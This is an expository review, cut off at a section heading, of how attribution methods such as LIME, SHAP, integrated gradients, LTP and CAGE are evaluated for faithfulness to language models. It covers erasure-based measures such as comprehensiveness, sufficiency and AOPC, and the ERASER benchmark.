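# Evaluating text attribution methods: faithfulness to the model and readability for people

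## What does a text attribution claim, and what makes it good?

A text attribution is a set of scores, one for each word or phrase of an input text, that measure how much each part influenced a language model's output. It is usually shown as highlighting, with the darkest colour on the words with the highest scores. Researchers compute attributions because the models are too large for anyone to follow their calculations, and because people who act on an output, such as doctors, judges and fact-checkers, may want to know what it was based on. Dozens of methods have appeared over the last decade, and they often give different scores for the same sentence, so evaluating attributions has become a research subject of its own. The scores should accurately reflect the model and be readable for people, but how far these two requirements conflict is an open question.

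Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) introduced *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, and ran several methods on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The sentence mocks the film, but a sentiment classifier (a model that sorts text into positive, neutral and negative) gave "positive" a probability of 0.92. (This follows the paper's printed output; its running text swaps the labels.) Four of the methods produced the scores below. A higher score means a larger contribution to "positive", and a negative score means evidence against it.

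| Word | SHAP (Shapley values) | LIME | Gradient | Integrated gradients (times input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

According to the SHAP scores, both occurrences of "great" affected the classifier's output and "nap" had no effect. According to the LIME scores, "nap" was the strongest evidence for a favourable review and the second "great" was the strongest evidence against one. Attanasio and colleagues erased words and recorded how the probability changed. They favoured the SHAP explanation, concluding that "great" pushes this classifier towards "positive" whatever surrounds it.

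### How the methods arrive at their scores

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one word, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. *AISA* (2026), a framework for safety work in highway construction, still uses this plain form. It scores word $w_j$ as $p_k(x) - p_k(x - w_j)$, where $x$ is the text and $k$ is the class that the model found most probable. A negative score means that the model gave that class a higher probability without the word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a variant based on the log-likelihood of the correct label and found some negative scores in film reviews. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made their network assign a higher probability to the correct label, strong praise. Leave-one-out works poorly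 when words are redundant. For example, a toy classifier might give "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a text contains "great" at least once, and 0.1 otherwise. If a sentence contains "great" twice, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though no other word affects the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which deletes many words at once. It draws random subsets of the sentence's words, runs the model on each subset, and fits a linear formula to the results, in which every word adds a fixed amount when it is present. Subsets closer to the full sentence count for more in the fit. The fitted weights are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

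$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the text, and the second becomes infinite once $g$ uses more than $K$ words. Ribeiro and colleagues added that cap because no user can digest hundreds of weights, so a readability requirement has sat inside one of the standard methods from the start. For the toy classifier, a weighted fit gives each "great" something between 0 and 0.4, depending on how steeply the weighting falls off with distance. The scores also carry uncertainty of their own, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated, since LIME learns its formula from a sample.

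Gradient methods score words without erasing any. A language model turns each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used the absolute value of that rate as the score. They also reported a case in which the score is misleading. A simple recurrent network classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet the high scores were all in the second clause. Given that clause alone, the network confidently classified it as positive, so the negative classification must have come from the first clause, despite its low scores.

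A gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it is zero wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only variable gets no credit for the output. The paper proposes integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, embeddings of zero) to the actual input. The scores then sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

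Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods under this scheme and called the result SHAP. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

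$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all words, $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. In the toy case, whichever "great" is added first gets 0.8 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.4. A sentence of twenty words has more than a million subsets, so software approximates the sum. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one score per input part, only this one satisfies three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, absent parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when its contribution grows. LIME also adds up one score per part, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weighting by rule of thumb, and with that weighting it does not in general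 recover the Shapley values.

Two identical words in one very simple classifier can therefore score anything from 0 to 0.4 without any of the scores being a mistake. Leave-one-out measures what a word adds when all the others are present, whereas a Shapley value averages what it adds over every subset of the other words. Even integrated gradients and Shapley values, which both distribute the same total, can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both variables and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the whole change, while Shapley values split it equally between the two variables. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

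Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in a survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every method requires some of the same choices, such as what it means for a word to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which altered texts count as nearby, and different choices give different scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Sarpong and Commey infer that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This seems to go a little too far as practical advice. An explanation can be inaccurate even under its own assumptions, for example if it is computed from too few samples, and some columns of the table may be more useful than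 others to somebody who wants to know what the classifier relied on in the nap sentence.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

That person wants faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked, or by asking people directly.

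Jacovi and Goldberg name readability as a separate quality but say little about it. It is best defined as how easily a person can understand an explanation, whether or not the explanation is convincing or true. Later writers often treat it as part of plausibility. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, describes plausibility as explanations appearing coherent and understandable. Combining the two is unhelpful for anyone asking what is lost by making explanations more readable, because they can vary separately. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared four kinds of written explanation whose reading level stayed between 9.9 and 11.2 US school grades, while an automatic score for how strongly they supported the proposed answer ranged from 0.489 to 0.695.

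An attribution can be faithful, plausible or readable without being either of the other two. A linear classifier adds up a fixed weight for every word, so a list of all its weights for a long newsgroup post is perfectly faithful. But the list has several hundred entries, too many for anyone to absorb, and the heaviest weights are on header words such as "Posting", which few people would find a sensible reason for anything. If lawyers marked several hundred scattered words in a forty-page contract as decisive, and their marks were presented as the explanation of a model's verdict without consulting the model, the explanation would be plausible, because a lawyer would agree with each mark. But it would take an hour to read and have no connection to the model. Highlighting "for a" in the nap sentence is readable at a glance, but it isn't convincing, and it isn't faithful either if the SHAP scores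 are roughly right.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation would be false by design. They worry more about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it shows how the model reached that prediction. The problem has become more pressing because large language models can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that research on these self-explanations had overemphasised plausibility, and Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*,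 judge that the size and architecture of language models increase the tension between faithfulness and plausibility.

### Why every test of faithfulness is indirect

Attributions need to be tested for faithfulness even when people can run the model themselves and print every weight and intermediate value. Those numbers don't directly show which words mattered, which is what an attribution is meant to show. Lundberg and Lee argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model can't be, because it is too hard to understand. Any shorter account of a complex model is an approximation and leaves something out.

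People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to test against. Human raters instead measure how plausible an explanation is, which can differ widely from how faithful it is. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME attributed one of its predictions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A rater would have marked that explanation down as absurd, but it was probably faithful, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

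In that case, the training data provided a way to check the attribution. Usually there is none, so we can't tell whether a strange attribution comes from a problem with the model or the method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate three possible causes: a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, and inputs made unnatural by the test itself. They therefore based the design of their method on axioms instead of tests. But axioms only move the choice elsewhere, as the $\min$ example shows.

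Those who do test have to assume something about how reasoning shows in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and found that they rely on three such assumptions.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A researcher who accepts this can call a method unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same predictions. If an explanation implies a decision, as a short list of rules can, the researcher can also call it unfaithful when that decision differs from the model's. But two models might reason differently and still agree, just as two people can calculate the same product in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless adopt a similar principle as an axiom, requiring identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. This is defensible if an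 attribution only describes how inputs influence outputs, but much less so if it is meant to describe the steps in between. In practice, a researcher can only confirm that two models agree on the inputs they tried. A related check is whether a method's output changes when the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the finding of Adebayo and colleagues that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised.

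The prediction assumption says that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method therefore fails if its scores change sharply between two nearly identical texts that receive the same answer. With images, a researcher can change every pixel slightly and compare the scores. Text can't be changed so slightly, because replacing even one word may change the meaning, so Jacovi and Goldberg find such tests hard to apply to language.

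Most of the tests used on text rely on the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Under this assumption, a heat map can be faithful, and one can test it by erasing the words it ranks highest and checking whether the model's answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption without endorsing it, and it fails in the examples above. The two "greats" in the toy classifier are not independent, since each makes the other superfluous, and a word like "though" changes how much the clauses around it count. One response is hierarchical attribution, which merges words into groups and scores the groups.

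All three assumptions are more useful for refuting an explanation than for confirming it. One counter-example shows that a method is not perfectly faithful, and every approximation has at least one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose rating methods by their degree of faithfulness rather than as simply faithful or unfaithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* still adopts this view.

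Researchers use "ablation" for two different operations. Sundararajan and colleagues write of "ablating a feature" and Sun of ablating highlighted tokens, and both mean removing something from the input. In machine learning more widely, an ablation is an experiment in which researchers change or remove one component or constraint of a method, hold the rest fixed, and see what difference it makes. Both meanings can easily appear in one paper, because researchers who remove a constraint from an attribution method may well judge the result by erasing words. From here on, this report uses "erasure" for removing words from an input and "ablation" only for experiments that change the method.

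## How do erasure tests score faithfulness?

An erasure test starts from a prediction about the model. If an attribution ranks the right words highest, the model's answer should lose much of its probability when those words disappear, and keep most of it when only those words remain. Researchers turn this into a number in six steps:

1. Rank the words of a text by their attribution scores.
2. Cut the ranking at some point, such as the top 10% of words.
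3. Erase the words above the cut.
4. Rerun the model on what is left.
5. Subtract the new probability of the model's original answer from the old one.
6. Average these differences over several cuts, and then over all the texts in a dataset.

The model stays the same throughout. The researchers keep tracking its original answer, even if the model would give a different answer for the shortened text.

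### From a ranking to a score

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted earlier proposals into two measures that researchers still use. Both apply to a rationale, a subset of the input words offered as the reason for a prediction. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to class $j$, its prediction for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

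$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the rationale is removed, so a faithful rationale should score high. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale is left, so a faithful rationale should score low. The name is confusing because a low sufficiency score means the words are sufficient. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident after the erasure.

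Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for some review, and an attribution ranks the review's words. These invented numbers show what the test would record:

| Words in the rationale | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Top two | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | 0.445 | | 0.13 |

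The two measures detect different errors. Suppose a text contains "great" twice, and the toy classifier from the previous section needs only one. A rationale with one "great" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that word alone keeps the probability at 0.9. The other "great" remains after the erasure, so the comprehensiveness is also 0, which shows that the rationale left something out. Now suppose a classifier gives 0.9 if both "not" and "bad" occur and 0.1 otherwise. A rationale consisting of "bad" has a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the highest possible here, although it omits half of the evidence. Its sufficiency is also 0.8, which shows the omission.

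Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness penalises long rationales. A rationale that contains the entire text has a sufficiency of exactly 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness, but it doesn't show which words mattered to the model. A fair comparison therefore requires every method to select the same number of words.

But how many? An attribution scores every word and does not say where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues offered two solutions. The simpler one is to keep as many words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. This takes only two reruns of the model per text, but everything then depends on one threshold. Their other solution follows a test that Samek and colleagues had designed for images, which removes regions of a picture in order of importance and tracks the output. Applied to text, it uses several cuts and averages the falls. The result is the area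 over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \bigl[ m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of cuts and $r_k$ contains the tokens (words or pieces of words) above the $k$-th cut. DeYoung and colleagues set the cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They define the AOPC for sufficiency in the same way, with $m(r_k)_j$ as the second term.

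The sum starts at $k = 0$, where the test has erased nothing and the fall is zero, but this empty cut still counts in the divisor. In the example, including it lowers the mean comprehensiveness from 0.445 to $(0 + 0.32 + 0.57)/3 = 0.297$, with the same model and ranking. For sufficiency, the formula read literally raises the mean instead, because keeping the top zero words means running the model on an empty text. If the classifier gave an empty text 0.50, the mean sufficiency would rise from 0.13 to 0.227. Including or omitting the empty cut doesn't change which of two methods scores better on the same texts with the same cuts, but it does make scores from different papers incomparable. Some papers also use the name AOPC for the fall at a single cut, averaged only over texts, which in the example would be 0.32 or 0.57. Readers therefore need the list of cuts to interpret an AOPC score.

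Other researchers plot the same data as a deletion curve, which shows the probability of the original answer against the share of the text erased. A good ranking makes the curve drop steeply at the start. They report the area under the curve, where lower is better, instead of the area over it, where higher is better. Over the three points of the example (0.92, 0.60 and 0.35), the average probability left is 0.623 and the average fall is 0.297. These add up to the starting value of 0.92, so either number determines the other.

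### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung and colleagues created ERASER because papers on explaining language models had used different datasets and measures, which made their results hard to compare. It combines seven existing datasets in one format, each with rationales that people marked. In Evidence Inference, the model reads a report of a clinical trial and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. In BoolQ, it answers yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. In Movie Reviews, it decides whether a review is favourable or unfavourable, and in FEVER, whether source texts support or refute a claim. MultiRC has reading questions that require several sentences to answer, and CoS-E has multiple-choice questions about common sense. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

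The distinction between sufficiency and comprehensiveness also applies to the human rationales. An annotator who has found one sentence that refutes a claim has no reason to look for a second, so the marked words are usually enough to justify the answer but may not include all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid annotators to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

DeYoung and colleagues tried two kinds of model on the benchmark. In the first kind, one module selects snippets of the text and another makes the prediction from those snippets alone. Because of this restriction, they regard these models as faithful by construction and report no erasure scores for them. Their reasoning holds for the second module but doesn't explain why the first module selected those snippets.

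The second kind is an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. For five datasets they built it on BERT, the standard pretrained language model of the time, and for the two with the longest texts they used older word vectors. They then ranked the tokens by attention (the weights with which the network combines its representations of the tokens), by gradient, by LIME, and at random. The classifier was the same each time, so any difference within a row of this table comes from the ranking. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second, both as AOPC.

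| Dataset (average tokens) | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (4,761) | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ (3,583) | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews (774) | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (327) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
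| MultiRC (303) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (28) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (16) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME had the best score on both measures in six of the seven datasets. The exception was Evidence Inference, where the classifier was poor and erasing words barely affected comprehensiveness scores under any ranking. Attention did much worse than LIME. On FEVER it was hardly better than a random ranking, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than random. Yet attention agreed with the human rationales more closely than LIME did on five of the datasets.

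LIME's lead is real but expected, because LIME, like the test, deletes words and records how the probability changes. This similarity is not a problem if faithfulness just means predicting the effect of erasure. It is more of a concern for anyone who wants to know what the model did with the intact text, because the test may put methods that never erase words at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

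The other columns need to be compared with the random column. LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 on e-SNLI is poor by itself but better than the 0.487 for a random order. Both scores are probably poor largely because the texts are short. An e-SNLI item averages 16 tokens, so the cuts at 1% and 5% both come to less than one token, and no ranking can preserve a prediction with almost no text left.

DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and offered their measures as a starting point. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to privilege any one metric. They also released the test sets publicly, partly because they considered the choice of metrics unsettled.

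### Erasing parts of a prompt

When an erasure test is run on a classifier, the obvious number to track is the probability of the predicted class. A large language model produces a probability for every possible next token at each step, and its output may run to hundreds of tokens, so researchers have to decide which of these probabilities to track before running the test.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the model a task with a fixed set of answers. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, using five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The eight datasets contained multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions, sentiment classification and sentence pairs, so ERASER's formulas applied unchanged, including the empty first cut. They chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly because Chan and colleagues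 had compared these two measures with four others and found that they favoured more faithful explanations and took little compute. They scored tokens with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of word subsets, and used cuts at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Both methods sample randomly, so they averaged over three runs, with 200 texts per dataset.

Tropeano and colleagues tested what happens to explanations when engineers remove some of a model's attention layers to reduce the compute it needs. They removed up to 16 layers, one at a time. Accuracy often stayed high, but faithfulness often got worse and sometimes fluctuated considerably while accuracy was stable. However, comprehensiveness may drop either because the attribution has become less accurate or because the smaller model reacts less when words are missing.

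#### Following a single token

When the answer is one word, the test can track the probability of that word as the next token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used this test to evaluate a new attribution method, LTP. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the model's final internal vector with a stored vector for that token. LTP carries the answer's stored vector backwards through the network, layer by layer, using linear approximations where the network is not linear. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. LTP needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of input tokens.

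Jantsch and colleagues erased a token by setting its embedding to zero. Their two measures, disruption and recovery, are similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they record the remaining probability instead of the drop. A low disruption score therefore means erasing the top tokens disrupted the model a lot, and a high recovery score means the top tokens alone restored the answer. They summarised each curve by its area and subtracted disruption from recovery to get a total. The table gives disruption and recovery for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets: Known 1000 (completing factual statements), SQuAD v2.0 (answering questions from a paragraph) and IMDb (classifying film reviews).

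| Ranking | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.22 / 22.78 | 50.64 / 52.39 | 84.44 / 85.93 |
| Gradient | 12.14 / 22.94 | 49.95 / 46.68 | 84.52 / 84.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.92 / 24.49 | 17.92 / 79.53 | 81.29 / 92.41 |
| Attention, last layer | 5.26 / 24.83 | 21.96 / 82.04 | 79.68 / 91.57 |
| Attention, mean | 6.57 / 25.78 | 17.06 / 89.46 | 79.89 / 91.42 |
| LTP | 5.79 / 33.88 | 17.73 / 92.51 | 69.34 / 99.51 |

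LTP has the highest total on all three datasets, but last-layer attention has a better (lower) disruption score on Known 1000, and mean attention has a better one on SQuAD. LTP's lead in total score over the next best method is smallest on SQuAD (74.78 against 72.40 for mean attention), where the answer usually depends on one short span. The lead is larger on Known 1000 (28.09 against 19.57) and largest on IMDb (30.17 against 11.89). IMDb reviews repeat their verdict in many words, so erasing tokens has little effect unless the ranking finds most of the relevant ones.

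These results also differ from ERASER's, where gradients had a higher comprehensiveness than a random order on every dataset and attention was the weakest of the three methods. In this experiment, plain gradients have a lower total than a random order on two of the three datasets, and attention is among the strongest competitors. The two experiments use different models, ways of erasing tokens, and attention weights, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. But the comparison suggests that a ranking of methods from BERT-sized classifiers is a poor guide to their ranking on large language models.

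#### Following a whole response

Longer outputs require a probability for the entire response. A language model provides one, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The researcher saves the model's original response, erases part of the prompt, and feeds the saved response back in token by token, reading off the probability of each. The model never gets to write a new response. If it did, there would be two different texts and no common quantity to subtract.

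Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36. If erasing a word from the prompt reduces the second probability to 0.2 and leaves the others alone, the product falls to 0.09. That is a fall of 0.27 in probability, or 1.39 in log-probability, and all of it comes from one token. Unlike a fall in probability, a fall in log-probability has no upper limit, so long responses can produce very large scores.

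When a test feeds the response back in, the model can copy from earlier parts of the response instead of relying on the prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions that a probe left Earth in 1997, and the model responds: "It left in 1997. The launch year was therefore 1997." Erasing the date from the prompt makes the first "1997" much less probable, but may hardly affect the second, which the model can copy from the first. A test that tracks only the final sentence, because it contains the answer, could then show that the date in the prompt had little effect. The result therefore depends on which response tokens the test includes.

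Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, track the log-probability of the whole fixed response. Their attribution score for a prompt token is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability when that token is unknown. They calculate the second probability by trying every token in the vocabulary in that position and averaging the results, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it in that context. This avoids leaving a gap in the prompt but takes a lot of computing. They compared the method with five others on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a normalised AOPC, replacing tokens instead of deleting them, and report that it was better than the others or close to them in most cases. The comparison is too small to rank the methods, since it used only seven prompts and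 six models, none above 1.7 billion parameters.

Researchers also have to divide the prompt into units to erase. Single tokens give the finest detail, but one token rarely matters much in a long prompt, and erasing tokens one by one requires many reruns. Erasing whole sentences takes fewer reruns and leaves more natural text, but it doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered. Researchers must also decide whether the instructions can be erased. Jantsch and colleagues erased tokens only in the paragraph or review on SQuAD and IMDb and left the rest of the prompt intact. Tropeano and colleagues scored the task prompt along with the text. In that design, a word such as "sentiment" in the instructions can rank highly, because without it the model may not know what to answer.

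Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, erase whole sentences. Their method, CAGE, addresses the attribution side of the copying problem. Existing methods measure the prompt's direct influence on each part of a response but ignore the influence of earlier parts. For each generated sentence, CAGE scores the influence of every earlier sentence in the prompt and response, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then traces this influence back along every path to the prompt. Suppose 0.4 of the influence on a final answer comes from prompt sentence A and 0.6 from an intermediate step that the model wrote, and that this step came entirely from prompt sentence B. Existing methods would attribute the answer only to A, whereas CAGE gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B.

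To test this, Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked and replacing one more each time. After each step they recorded the probability of the original output, then reported the area under the resulting deletion curve, where lower is better. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 500 examples from each of three datasets. MorehopQA questions require combining facts from a long text. In Facts, the model must list some of the claims in its prompt, and Math contains word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. CAGE can be added to any existing method, so for Qwen 3 8B, each cell below gives the area without CAGE and then with it.

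| Base method | MorehopQA | Facts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
| Sentence perturbation | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

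Across four models and two versions of the area measure, CAGE improved the score in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which checks whether the scores cover sentences already known to be relevant. But the gains in the 120 comparisons were uneven, and some were as small as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184. In the table, CAGE lowers the area by a fifth to a quarter for ReAGent and sentence perturbation, and by less than 10% for the other three methods.

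The choice of base method matters at least as much. Context length probing without CAGE has a lower area than integrated gradients with CAGE on all three datasets. The test's design may explain part of this, because context length probing and sentence perturbation both compute their scores by replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test does. It can't explain all of it, since ReAGent substitutes words predicted by another language model and still does about as well as sentence perturbation.

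## Why does the way words are erased change which method wins?

LIME's good scores on the ERASER benchmark may partly reflect how closely it resembles the test. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) goes further and argues that an erasure test is itself an attribution method. Computing AOPC by deleting only one word gives exactly that word's leave-one-out score. On this view, a good test result shows only that two attribution methods agree, and a method should do best on the tests that most resemble it.

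### One classifier, three winners

To demonstrate this, Ju and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to label film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. It reached 86.4% accuracy. They then used it to compare three attribution methods under different erasure rules, which are the ways a test removes a word.

The first method, leave-one-out, deletes a word. The second, Marg, by Kim and colleagues, replaces the word with likely substitutes. BERT originally learned by filling gaps in text, so it can give a probability for every word that might fill a gap. To score "good" in "a good film", Marg runs the classifier on versions such as "a new film" and "a great film", averages the outputs using BERT's probabilities as weights, and compares the average with the output for the original sentence. The third, HEDGE, is a hierarchical attribution method. It scores a word or phrase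 by replacing all the other words with padding tokens, which normally fill the empty space after a short text. The score is how far the resulting output lies from the classifier's boundary between positive and negative.

The tests changed 20% of the words in each sentence. Higher is better in every row.

| Erasure rule | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
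| Replace the top-ranked words with likely substitutes | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method wins when the evaluation erases words in the way closest to its own. When Ju and colleagues used the area under the deletion curve instead of AOPC, leave-one-out again won if words were deleted, and Marg again won if they were replaced with substitutes.

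The third row is weaker evidence than the other two because it changes which words the test erases as well as how. The important words stay in the text, so this is a kind of sufficiency test, and HEDGE might do well for that reason alone. The scores are also hard to interpret. The paper's formula for AOPC measures the fall in probability, so a method that keeps the right words should score low, yet Ju and colleagues count higher scores as better. The scores would make more sense if they measured the probability that remains.

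The first two rows differ only in the erasure rule, and the effect is smaller. Leave-one-out wins with deletion and Marg wins with substitutes, though Marg's lead is only 0.013. HEDGE comes last both times. All three methods score lower with substitutes than with deletion. This may be because a likely substitute often carries the same sentiment as the original word. If a test removes "superb" from "The acting is superb and I loved every minute", BERT's substitutes will probably also be words of praise, and the classifier's output will hardly change even though the attribution picked the right word.

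Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare attribution methods quantitatively. I think this goes further than their argument supports, because the test is identical to leave-one-out only when it erases a single word. In the toy example with two "greats", the leave-one-out scores are all zero, so the top two words are arbitrary. Shapley values rank both "greats" first, and deleting them together lowers the probability by 0.8. Leave-one-out would probably lose this deletion test, even though it uses the same erasure rule as the test. But the experiment shows that a claim about which method is more faithful is incomplete without the erasure rule, and that researchers who propose a new method can choose a rule that favours it.

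A method can also optimise the test score directly. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried a random search, which draws sets of words at random, runs the test on each set, and keeps the one with the best score. They gave most methods, including random search, about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons.

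### When the erased text is unlike the training data

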